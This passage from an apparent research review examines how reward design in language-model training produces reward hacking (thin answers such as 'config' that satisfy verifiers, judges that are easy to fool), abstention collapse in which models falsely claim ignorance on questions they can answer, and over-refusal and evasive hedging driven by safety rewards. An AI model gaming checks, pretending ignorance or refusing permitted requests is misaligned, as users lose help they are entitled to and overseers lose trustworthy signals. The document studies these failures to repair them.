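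The traps detect a few crude patterns and would miss a real but useless blog title. A hack rate of 7.60% therefore doesn't mean that the other 92.4% of responses were good.

### Models that comply more and answer worse

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same problem in leading commercial and open models. They gave each model IFBench prompts, used the verifiers to score the constraints, and had three judging models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate how well each response answered the request. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

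Yoon and colleagues tested whether those models were just worse at answering by removing the constraints and asking again. Without the constraints, every model in this comparison answered well. Adding them back lowered quality, with the largest drops in the models that satisfied constraints most often. DeepSeek V4 Pro's "No. 0 1 2 3 4" comes from this experiment.

This doesn't yet show that training on constraints caused the damage. A model that ignores a constraint can write the answer it would have written anyway, so some of the quality loss may come from complying. The models also differ in many other ways.

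A comparison within one family removes some of those differences. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints, or versions saved during training, from the openly released OLMo 3 family. Each pair had one checkpoint from the DPO stage and one from the reinforcement learning that followed. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the constraint reward isn't the only possible cause.

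The best evidence comes from models that Yoon and colleagues trained themselves with a reward for constraints alone. They used five setups: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a written chain of reasoning, and the same Tülu 3 model that Pyatkin and colleagues started from. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale of 1 to 10. Quality fell in all five setups. The biggest gains in compliance and the biggest losses in quality came on constraints about individual words, which the starting models did worst on. Answers to those prompts also became much shorter.

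Some of the fall in quality may be an unavoidable result of meeting the constraints. Quality dropped by 2.05 points on prompts where the starting model had broken the constraint and the trained model met it. But it also dropped by 1.26 points on prompts where the starting model had already met the constraint. Compliance didn't require that second drop, because the starting model had complied and still given better answers. This comparison is close to a direct test for a lopsided policy.

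One of these prompts is a request to explain what a piece of Python code does without using any word more than five times. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B explained the code in three sentences, met the constraint and scored 7 out of 10. After training with verifiers alone, it answered only "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

### A bonus for answers that fit the request

Yoon and colleagues then designed a reward, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), that doesn't need a judge. It starts from Bayes' rule, which in this case gives

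p(response | request, constraint) ∝ p(constraint | response, request) × p(response | request)

The first factor on the right is whether the response meets the constraint, which the verifier checks. The second is how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without any constraint. "Config", for example, would be a very strange reply to someone who had simply asked what the code does. Training with verifiers alone leaves this second factor out.

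Yoon and colleagues estimate the second factor by giving a frozen copy of the starting model the request without its constraint, then averaging the log-probability that this copy assigns to each token of the response. In one example, a user wants an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The starting model's answer averages −1.25, or a typical token probability of about 29%. The model trained with verifiers alone wrote one sentence of explanation and then stated that every sentence ends with an emoji. That response averages −5.05, or about 0.6% per token.

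Rewarding likelihood directly creates another reward that is easy to earn, because repetitive text is very easy to predict. When Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, the average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, much of it repetition, and the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF therefore rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without. The frozen copy scores both answers as replies to the plain request. The score of the constrained answer, ℓ₀, is normally the lower end of the range, and the score of the unconstrained answer, ℓ₁, is the upper end. During training, a response with verifier score v earns:

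| Average log-likelihood of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | v |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | v + 0.1, if v is above 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

A response gets the bonus if it fits the request at least as well as the starting model's own constrained answer. But a response that is more predictable than the unconstrained answer gets nothing, because its predictability may come from repetition.

Across the five setups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and raised quality slightly, to 4.59. When the trained model met a constraint that the starting model had broken, quality fell by only 0.28 points. Yoon and colleagues also ran three broader tests whose criteria cover both the constraints and the content. In these tests, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training with verifiers alone beat them in 14.

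Results from Qwen3-1.7B show that both ends of the range matter:

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifiers alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |

A stronger KL penalty is a simpler way to keep a model close to its original behavior, but it worked less well. When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty enough to keep quality at 3.98, constraint satisfaction reached only 23.00, barely above the starting model's 22.22.

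CALIF improves constraint satisfaction less than verifiers alone do, by an average of 7.66 points over the five setups compared with 17.95. Some of that difference must be compliance of the "config" kind, which no user would want, but how much is unclear from the averages. The method also assumes that the starting model already answers well. That model's answers set the range, so an excellent response that is more predictable than its usual one gets no reward.

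### Why a bonus of 0.1 can matter

The bonus is only a tenth of the reward for meeting every constraint. Such a small bonus probably works because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group. This explanation is inferred from the formulas, and Yoon and colleagues did not test it directly.

Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt meet the constraint, but four answer the request properly and four are as thin as "config". With the verifier alone, every advantage is zero. With the bonus, the good answers earn 1.1 and the thin ones earn 1.0. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the good answers get an advantage of +1 and the thin ones get −1. A bonus of 0.001 or 10 would give the same advantages.

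The effect is much weaker when some rollouts break the constraint. If four break it, two meet it with thin answers and two meet it with good ones, the advantages are −1.00, +0.90 and +1.09 respectively. The update then reinforces the thin answers almost as strongly as the good ones. The bonus should therefore matter more as the policy gets better at meeting constraints and every rollout passes in more groups. Prompts with several constraints probably delay this, since partial scores create other differences between rollouts.

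Two of Yoon and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tried bonuses from 0.001 to 1.0, and at every size CALIF improved constraint satisfaction and kept quality near its starting level. Without the division, a bonus of 0.001 should have almost no effect. When they removed the lower bound, so that thin answers also earned the bonus, quality fell to 2.16, the same as with verifiers alone. The small difference in reward between thin and full answers seems to have preserved quality.

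### Turning the content into constraints

Another approach is to write the content of a good answer into the list of constraints. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-7B without such content, on IFTrain, the training constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues published. On held-out prompts, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390, while the reward rose to its maximum. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911–12, with no word used more than four times, the model answered only "China" and received full marks.

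Their remedy, LIFT-Train, asks the model to write a document on a given topic, usually with an outline. Each constraint applies to one section. Programs check some constraints, such as the language or how often a word appears, and a judging model checks others that concern content, such as whether a section on the ice hockey world championships covers how they began. On tasks with an outline, following it makes up 10% of the reward and everything else 90%. The answer "China" would fail nearly all of these requirements.

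With LIFT-Train, the median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and answers no longer shrank as training went on. The lengths aren't comparable with those from IFTrain, because documents naturally run longer than chat replies. This result also held when Goldstein and colleagues dropped the outlines and used prompts that looked more like IFTrain's. The topics still differed, so content scoring is the most likely reason for the improvement but not the only possible one.

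However, the model learned much less about unfamiliar output constraints. LIFT-Train raised its IFBench score only from 27.0 to 27.8, compared with 43.0 after training on IFTrain. On AdvancedIF, which uses expert-written criteria, LIFT-Train raised the score from 39.2 to 40.1 and IFTrain lowered it to 37.4. LIFT-Train prevented the collapse, but these tests don't show that it made the model much better at following instructions in general.

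*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also splits the checking between code, which tests length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, which judges style and content. Each part gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their average. Training a version of Tülu 3 that hadn't yet been trained on preferences with this reward raised its IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. With code checks alone, its IFEval score reached only 74.7. A second starting model, a small reasoning model based on Qwen, fell from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval 2.

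Comparing the rise from 7.9 to 22.0 with the fall from 33.5 to 21.3 that Pyatkin and colleagues found doesn't establish whether the judge prevented a loss. The two Tülu models started at different stages and finished with nearly the same score, so the first model's score may have just been too low to fall much. The two teams' scores also aren't strictly comparable, since they report 39.9 and 34.5 for what appears to be the same finished Tülu 3 model.

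Averaging also still partly rewards meeting the constraints without answering the request, because a response that passes the code checks but fails the judge earns half the reward. Using the judge alone may create a different loophole. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the reward rose faster than with code checks, and they suspect the judge was easier to fool.

### How far to trust the quality scores

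Nearly all of these quality scores come from language models. Yoon and colleagues' judges give a single score from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. A user who asks for no more than 50 words will get less depth, and a judge that ignores the limit when rating the response may mark it down for obeying. So the 2.05-point fall on newly satisfied constraints reflects both neglect of the request and the lower scores that normally come with complying. The much smaller fall under CALIF suggests that most of the 2.05 points was avoidable, although CALIF satisfied fewer constraints and perhaps easier ones.

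Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 305 pairs of a constraint and a response. The judge accepted 45 of the 78 responses that the annotators said failed the constraint, and wrongly rejected only 6 of the 227 that they accepted. If a judge this lenient supplies the reward, it will often reward responses with missing content. When the judge had to read the whole document instead of the relevant section, it accepted 68 of the 78 failures.

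A judge's scores are also a less trustworthy measure of quality once a model has been trained to raise them. Yoon and colleagues tried replacing the likelihood range with a judge that used the same instructions as their quality test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the Tülu 3 model scored 5.43 for quality, against 5.23 with CALIF, but it had been trained on something very close to the test. CALIF doesn't use a judge's score during training, so its quality results are less open to this objection.

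The main finding doesn't depend on small differences between scores. Readers can see for themselves that "config" explains nothing, and word counts are enough to show that the answers shrank in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment. The judges are less useful for measuring how much worse the answers became. A fall from 4.51 to 2.96 is large on their scale, but we don't know how much worse off it leaves users.

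### Constraints that leave no good answer

Pyatkin and colleagues describe another prompt that, like the tiramisu recipe that can't repeat a word, may have no good answer. It asks for a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, and the best summary almost certainly won't look like that. The team went through the IFBench prompts by hand to remove cases where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint. But a constraint can allow an answer and still make it worse, so some loss of quality on IFBench is not evidence of a lopsided policy.

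Training prompts get less attention. Pyatkin and colleagues keep a list of constraints that contradict each other, but they attach constraints to randomly chosen requests, so a problem about flower prices can come with a requirement to use the word "shoulder". Guo and colleagues' filter removes prompts that a model never passes in eight attempts. This removes impossible prompts, but also many that are merely hard. A model that passes a prompt 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three.

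Peng and colleagues work backward from an existing response. A language model lists constraints that the response already satisfies, a script adds a length limit based on its length, and these become part of the prompt. If the original response was good, at least one good answer meets every constraint, though the policy being trained may not be able to produce it.

The rewards also have different effects when no good answer is possible. With verifiers alone, the model learns to give up on the request. If a response must pass both checks, every response fails and the model learns nothing from the prompt. CALIF partly adjusts for this because its lower bound comes from the starting model's attempt at the same constrained prompt. If the constraint forces odd wording in that attempt, the bound drops, and an awkward but honest answer can still earn the bonus.

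## Saying "I don't know" to avoid being wrong

A user who asks a factual question wants a correct answer, but would usually prefer no answer to a false one. Designers can train for both by rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones, but a model can then avoid every penalty by never answering. Experiments with this kind of reward are only analogous to rewarding intent and success, because they give each response a single score with no separate term for intent.

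### When answering pays

A common scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, answering earns an average of

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Answering gains points on average when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4, the threshold is 80%. Answering then gains an average of 0.5 points on a question the model gets right 90% of the time, and loses 0.5 on one it gets right 70% of the time. With λ = 1, the threshold is 50%.

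Abstaining is safe under this rule because it always scores 0, while an answer may lose λ points. The model can also abstain with the same few words on every question, so training that makes those words more likely on hard questions can easily make them more likely on easy ones.

Telling a model about the penalty has little effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompts with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to earlier training that rewarded only correct answers, which makes a guess at least as good as an abstention. To change this, designers have to include the penalty in the training reward.

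### A gate that closes

Xujun Che and colleagues analyze what the rule does during training in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−v), where v is a number that training can raise or lower. Suppose its answer to a question would be correct with probability q. Answering is then worth m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average, and the average reward changes with v at a rate of

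σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × m

As with a rarely earned reward, the factor in front of m becomes very small. It falls to about 0.001 when the model answers one time in a thousand. At that point, even questions the model would get right have very little effect on the gate.

A KL penalty might seem to prevent this. If v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the penalty's coefficient, the penalty pulls the gate back at a rate of

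σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × β(v₀ − v)

This has the same factor in front, so the pull toward the starting model fades along with the reward signal. The penalty for never answering is also limited. For a model that initially answered 88% of questions, it would be about 2.1β, or 0.02 points per question at β = 0.01. Che and colleagues note that a KL penalty with the two distributions in the opposite order would grow without limit and keep the model answering sometimes, but designers don't normally use it.

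In the class of policies they analyze, the collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share the parameters that control the gate, and those parameters can separate easy questions from hard ones only slowly.
- Abstaining is an action the model can choose during training.

Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. With λ = 4, answering an easy question earns an average of 0.5 points, and answering a hard one loses an average of 3. If each question had its own gate, training would open the gates for the easy questions and close them for the hard ones. With a shared gate, the push to close it from the hard questions is six times as strong as the push to open it from the easy ones, so the gate closes for both.

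In this example, a model that answers every question averages −1.25 points per question. As it stops answering, its average rises toward zero, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. Zero is a poor result, because a model that answered the easy questions and abstained on the hard ones would average 0.25. Anyone watching only the reward would see steady improvement, but tracking how often the model answers would reveal the problem.

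### How GRPO can replace the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this further. Suppose the model has nearly stopped answering, so that a group of eight rollouts contains seven abstentions and one answer with reward r. The mean is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r|√7/8, so the answer's advantage is

(r − r/8) / (|r|√7/8) = ±√7, or about ±2.65

The size of r cancels out, so a correct answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65 whether the designer set λ to 1, 4 or 100. The penalty is effectively always 1, which makes the threshold for answering 50%.

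With λ = 4, a model that is right 70% of the time on a question should abstain, but these updates push it to answer. Once answers become common in the group, the designed penalty starts to matter again and pushes the model back toward abstaining. Che and colleagues show that the answer rate on such questions settles at a level that depends on the group size. On questions the model gets right less than half the time, both effects push it toward abstaining.

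Some training systems discard groups in which every rollout has the same reward and sample new ones. According to the same analysis, this doesn't help, because each update contains more signal but takes proportionally more rollouts to produce.

### Questions the model could still answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions, some that the model usually got right and some that it usually got wrong. They used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalization couldn't have caused the collapse.

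On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. Whenever the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers.

They then repeated the training without the reward updates from questions the model usually got wrong, leaving everything else the same. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. This is good evidence that penalties on hard questions had made the model refuse easy ones.

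A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. The collapse may therefore be temporary, but stopping training at step 5,000 would have left a model that refused nearly everything.

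Che and colleagues built the training mix so that answering everything would lose points. Both models come from the same family, and each had to choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse. The experiment shows that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how common it is in ordinary training.

### Training a confidence report

Their repair removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and also gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

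αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on correctness. The squared term, known as the Brier score, encourages honest confidence. If the model is right 70% of the time, its average squared error is 0.21 when it reports 0.7, 0.25 when it reports 0.9 and 0.30 when it reports 1.

Rewarding only honest confidence would encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, but it earns 1 if it deliberately answers wrong and reports zero confidence. The correctness term removes this incentive as long as its weight, α, is greater than 1. With α = 2, as in the experiments, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate mistake still earns 1.

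The system abstains only after training, when it withholds any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). The model therefore cannot learn during training to avoid wrong answers by abstaining. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of questions answered and 94% accuracy.

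In these experiments, Che and colleagues took the model's confidence from a small linear layer that reads its internal state. They did not test confidence that the model states in words. Earlier work suggests that stated confidence tracks the model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. The method also needs reliable grading. If a judging model gives credit for vague answers, the reward no longer encourages fully honest confidence.

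Confidence reports also don't always work better than training a model to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics problems, using a model that states its confidence in words. The methods did equally well when wrong answers carried no penalty, but the model trained to abstain scored higher whenever wrong answers were penalized.

*Knowing When to Quit* takes another approach that leaves the language model unchanged. As the model writes, a small network uses the model's internal state to estimate the chance that the final answer will be correct. If the estimate falls below a chosen value, the system stops the response. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the system withheld 90% of responses, 64% of the rest were correct, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. If the model isn't very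 capable, even a good estimate can therefore leave most questions unanswered.

### Changing what abstention earns

Designers can also adjust the reward for abstaining. If a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns a, answering pays when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried four values of a on two models, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The second column is calculated from the formula:

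| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right needed to answer | Granite-3.3-2B: abstains / correct | Qwen-3-4B: abstains / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% / 49.1% | 0% / 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% / 46.4% | 6.5% / 60.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% / 15% | 16% / 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% / 0% | 41% / 48% |

The questions had four possible answers, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. At −0.5, even a random guess is as good as abstaining, and neither model abstained.

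The difference between the models at higher abstention rewards fits the theory that a model collapses into abstaining only when answering every question would earn less than always abstaining. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering everything would earn it an average of −0.06. Abstaining earns more than that at both 0 and 0.3, the two settings where Granite mostly stopped answering. Qwen got 67.5% right, so answering everything would earn it an average of 0.35, slightly more than always abstaining would earn even at 0.3.

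Granite abstained on every question when the abstention reward was 0.3, but this may not have earned it the most reward it could get. With an abstention reward of 0, it learned to answer about a fifth of the questions and got most of those right. That behavior would earn 0.324 per question if the abstention reward were 0.3, compared with 0.300 for never answering. However, Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so the difference could easily be chance.

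A similar experiment provides stronger evidence that training can miss a better policy. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with a reward of 0 for abstaining and a penalty, λ, of between 0 and 20 for wrong answers. With λ between 1 and 5, the model abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, and fewer than 2% of its responses were wrong. With λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and then fell back to 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything, which earns 0. The model trained with λ = 10 would have averaged 0.559 under the λ = 20 penalty, so the same starting model could have learned a much better policy.

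The risk of a formatting error may have added to the pressure to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues deducted λ/2 points (10 points at λ = 20) for a malformed or overlong response. Attempting a long solution was therefore risky even when the model could solve the puzzle.

Abstention can be hard to learn when a model rarely does it. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Granite initially said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, its abstention rate was zero, because the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then taught another copy to abstain on problems the original got wrong, and only afterwards started reinforcement learning. With an abstention reward of 0, this copy abstained on 96.1% of the problems and solved only 1.9%.

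### Training that avoided the collapse

The same three-valued reward can work well. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, with access to retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. On especially difficult questions, the model abstained 84.5% of the time. A model rewarded only for correctness answered more questions correctly overall (60.3%) but almost never abstained.

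Group comparisons help explain how one fixed reward can have different effects on easy and hard questions. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average and become more likely. If correct answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is above zero and abstentions become less likely. A single correct answer isn't always enough to make a group discourage abstention, although Wei and colleagues say it is. With one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is −0.5, so the abstentions still get a positive advantage.

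Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL may have avoided the collapse because answering every question didn't lose points on its training data. Consistent with this, Llama with retrieval was initially right slightly more often than wrong. But that explanation is incomplete, because when Wei and colleagues raised the abstention reward to 0.5, the model abstained on only 33.7% of questions, even though abstaining clearly earned more than answering everything. Losing points by answering everything seems necessary for a collapse, but not sufficient.

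One reason is that the model may improve while it trains. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics problems, of which it initially got 70.1% right. At that accuracy, answering everything gains points only if λ is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. With λ at about 9, two runs collapsed into false claims of ignorance. But with λ at about 3, a single run kept answering even though answering initially lost points.

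Their explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the model becomes accurate enough before it learns to abstain on most problems. With λ = 3, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once accuracy exceeds 75%, which is close to the model's starting accuracy. If the model passes that threshold while it still attempts many problems, training begins to favor answering. With λ = 9, the threshold is 90%.

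Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation on a logic task in which the model could either take a guaranteed reward for an unproven claim or try to prove the claim false. In some runs, attempts were rewarded only if the proof was valid. In others, attempts were rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start, so getting better at proofs didn't increase the reward. They compared nine pairs of runs in which the guaranteed reward was initially higher than the average reward for an attempt. All nine runs with random rewards collapsed. Of the nine that rewarded only valid proofs, five continued to produce honest attempts and two had no clear outcome. They didn't repeat this comparison for abstention.

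The race suggests training with a generous reward for attempts first, then a less generous one once the model has improved. For abstention, that would mean starting with a small λ and raising it later. On the harder version of the logic task, this schedule kept the model at least 67% honest in three runs. Models trained under the less generous reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, then partly recovered. *KARL* (2026) also trains in two stages, to avoid what it calls the "abstention trap". The first stage explores which questions the model can answer, and the second turns its wrong answers on the others into abstentions.

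### Rewards that depend on difficulty

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether the model nearly always gets a question right or never does. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *To Answer or to Abstain* that this can go badly wrong for agents that search for information. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. When Qwen2.5-7B trained from scratch with an abstention reward of 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of questions. With no abstention reward, it learned to answer 49.3% correctly, so by abstaining it earned about a tenth of the reward it could have earned by answering.

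Keeping the abstention reward small does little to prevent excessive refusals because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. In a group with no correct answers, an abstention worth 0.05 gets the same advantage as one worth 1. Such groups are probably common before the model learns to search. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching before reinforcement learning, it refused only 23.9% of questions, even with an abstention reward of 0.2.

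Their method, AWA-RL (Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning), estimates the model's chance p of answering each question correctly before training with abstention begins. The basic reward for abstaining is then

1 − p^γ

with p set to at least 0.05. The "courage" factor γ is between 0 and 1, and lower values favor answering. With γ = 1, answering pays when p is above 50%. With γ = 0.2, it pays above roughly 25%. A question with a 90% chance of success then has an abstention reward of only 0.02, while one with a 5% chance has a reward of 0.45.

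AWA-RL also adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the model abstains across the batch of questions. If the model abstains more often than the estimates predict, the reward falls, approaching −1 as the abstention rate nears 100%. For example, if the expected rate is 25% and the basic reward is 0.21, abstaining earns less than zero once the actual rate passes about 38%, so even a wrong answer then scores higher.

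With γ = 0.2, the model trained from scratch refused 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly. When training started from the model that had already learned to search, AWA-RL reduced correct answers only from 55.2% to 52.9%, while the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. Finding the best value of γ still takes trial and error, and Zhang and colleagues tested only one model. They also warn that the method may encourage more refusals on subjects the model knows less well, such as minority cultures.

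*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulty during training instead. For each question, it calculates p̂, the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. It starts with TruthRL's fixed rewards and the usual GRPO advantages, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is 1/6 and each abstention gains 0.67. If five answers are correct and one is wrong, each abstention loses 0.67.

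Changing the abstention reward itself would weaken the signal from rare correct answers, because GRPO compares every rollout with the group average. In the group with one correct answer, raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.67 would cut that answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54, while TIAR leaves it at 2.12. When Pan and colleagues changed the reward directly, average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with TruthRL's fixed rewards.

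The measured benefit of TIAR is small. It made better decisions about when to abstain than TruthRL's method on 17 of 31 datasets, and its average accuracy was 72.6, compared with 72.7 for TruthRL's method. Each result comes from a single training run. Reducing the adjustment to 0.3 of its normal strength gave worse results than either the full adjustment or none, which suggests that the training is unstable.

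TIAR discourages abstention on questions the model usually gets right, but it can't correct a model that has stopped answering. If every rollout in a group abstains, there are no attempts from which to calculate p̂, and every advantage is zero. AWA-RL provides no training signal from such a group either. But its falling abstention reward can help before the model stops answering entirely, because a single attempt in a group, even a wrong one, is enough to make answering more likely.

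## Refusing and hedging when safety is rewarded

A model may also decline to answer because a request looks dangerous. Developers encourage this with a safety reward, which differs from an intent reward because it enforces the developer's limits, and these may conflict with what the user wants. In training, though, the two rewards work the same way. A model can earn the safety reward immediately by refusing, while giving an answer that is both useful and safe takes skill.

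### An assistant that kept recommending therapy

An early example comes from the AI company Anthropic, where Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a model on comparisons by crowdworkers. In some conversations, the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. In others, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, which then counted as the worse one. One reward model learned from both kinds of comparison, and its single score was the reward. In some versions its training minimized

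L = L(helpfulness) + λ × L(harmlessness)

where each L measures how badly the reward model predicts the workers' choices, and λ sets how much the harmlessness comparisons count.

Many of the early policies overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, such as by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think that replying "I can't answer that" to a harmful prompt was probably enough to earn a very good score. This only requires the model to recognize harmful requests, which they expect is easier than learning to be helpful. The reward scores fit this explanation. The policy scored near the top of the range found in the comparison data on harmful prompts, while its scores on ordinary requests were still unexceptional. These scores show that training had pushed hardest on the reward for harmlessness, but they don't measure how many safe requests the model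 refused.

The model also had little chance to learn anything better than a refusal from the comparisons. Workers kept choosing the more harmful response, so the model mostly learned what to avoid. The comparisons included few sophisticated replies that explain the objection and perhaps persuade the person to drop the idea. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

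Larger reward models were less sensitive to the balance between the two goals. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that the larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

### Changing what the judges prefer

Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed the evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. They replaced the human judgments of harmlessness with those of a language model that compared responses against written principles. People still judged helpfulness, and one reward model again learned from both sets of judgments, so the method of combining the two goals hardly changed.

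Before reinforcement learning, the model also criticized and rewrote its own harmful responses, and was then trained on the rewritten versions, which rarely ended the conversation. Under this kind of reward, the score for a bare refusal depends on what the judge compares it with, and the judge was now comparing it with refusals that gave reasons. Bai and colleagues report that the resulting model was "virtually never evasive" and less harmful than their earlier models.

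The scores of evasive responses also depend on the evaluators' instructions. In this study, crowdworkers were told to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless responses. By their ratings, the older kind of model became less harmless late in its training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it was growing more evasive. The same change might have looked like an improvement under the earlier instructions, which asked only for the less harmful response.

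The model could also score well on the new reward by repeating stock phrases, which takes about as little skill as repeating a refusal. With too much training, it became overly harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

### Switching between two scores

Meta used two separate reward models for its chat model, one for safety and one for helpfulness. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the rule for combining their scores, S and H, which both run from 0 to 1:

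- R = S if the prompt has a safety tag or S is below 0.15
- R = H otherwise

Meta then rescaled R and subtracted a KL penalty.

On a tagged prompt, helpfulness has no effect on the reward. If the safety model gives a bare refusal and a careful, useful answer the same score, training doesn't favor the answer. On an untagged prompt, the reward for a refusal is normally its helpfulness score, which is presumably low. The rule should therefore encourage over-refusal mainly on tagged prompts and on safe prompts that resemble them.

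On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses with safety scores below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. Even an unsafe response that it catches may be rewarded more than a refusal. For example, on an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 earns more than a refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

Meta measured false refusals with a classifier that detects refusals. The rate on ordinary requests was about 0.05%, even when training used all the available safety data. It was much higher on 210 prompts that only looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The model sometimes had trouble with safe prompts that contained words like "bomb".

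Adding safety data raised the false-refusal rate on both sets of prompts and gradually eliminated the responses with the worst safety scores. The experiment varied the amount of data but not the switching rule, so it can't show how many of the refusals the rule caused.

### Adding points for following rules

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, added a second set of scores to a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

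total reward = reward model score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

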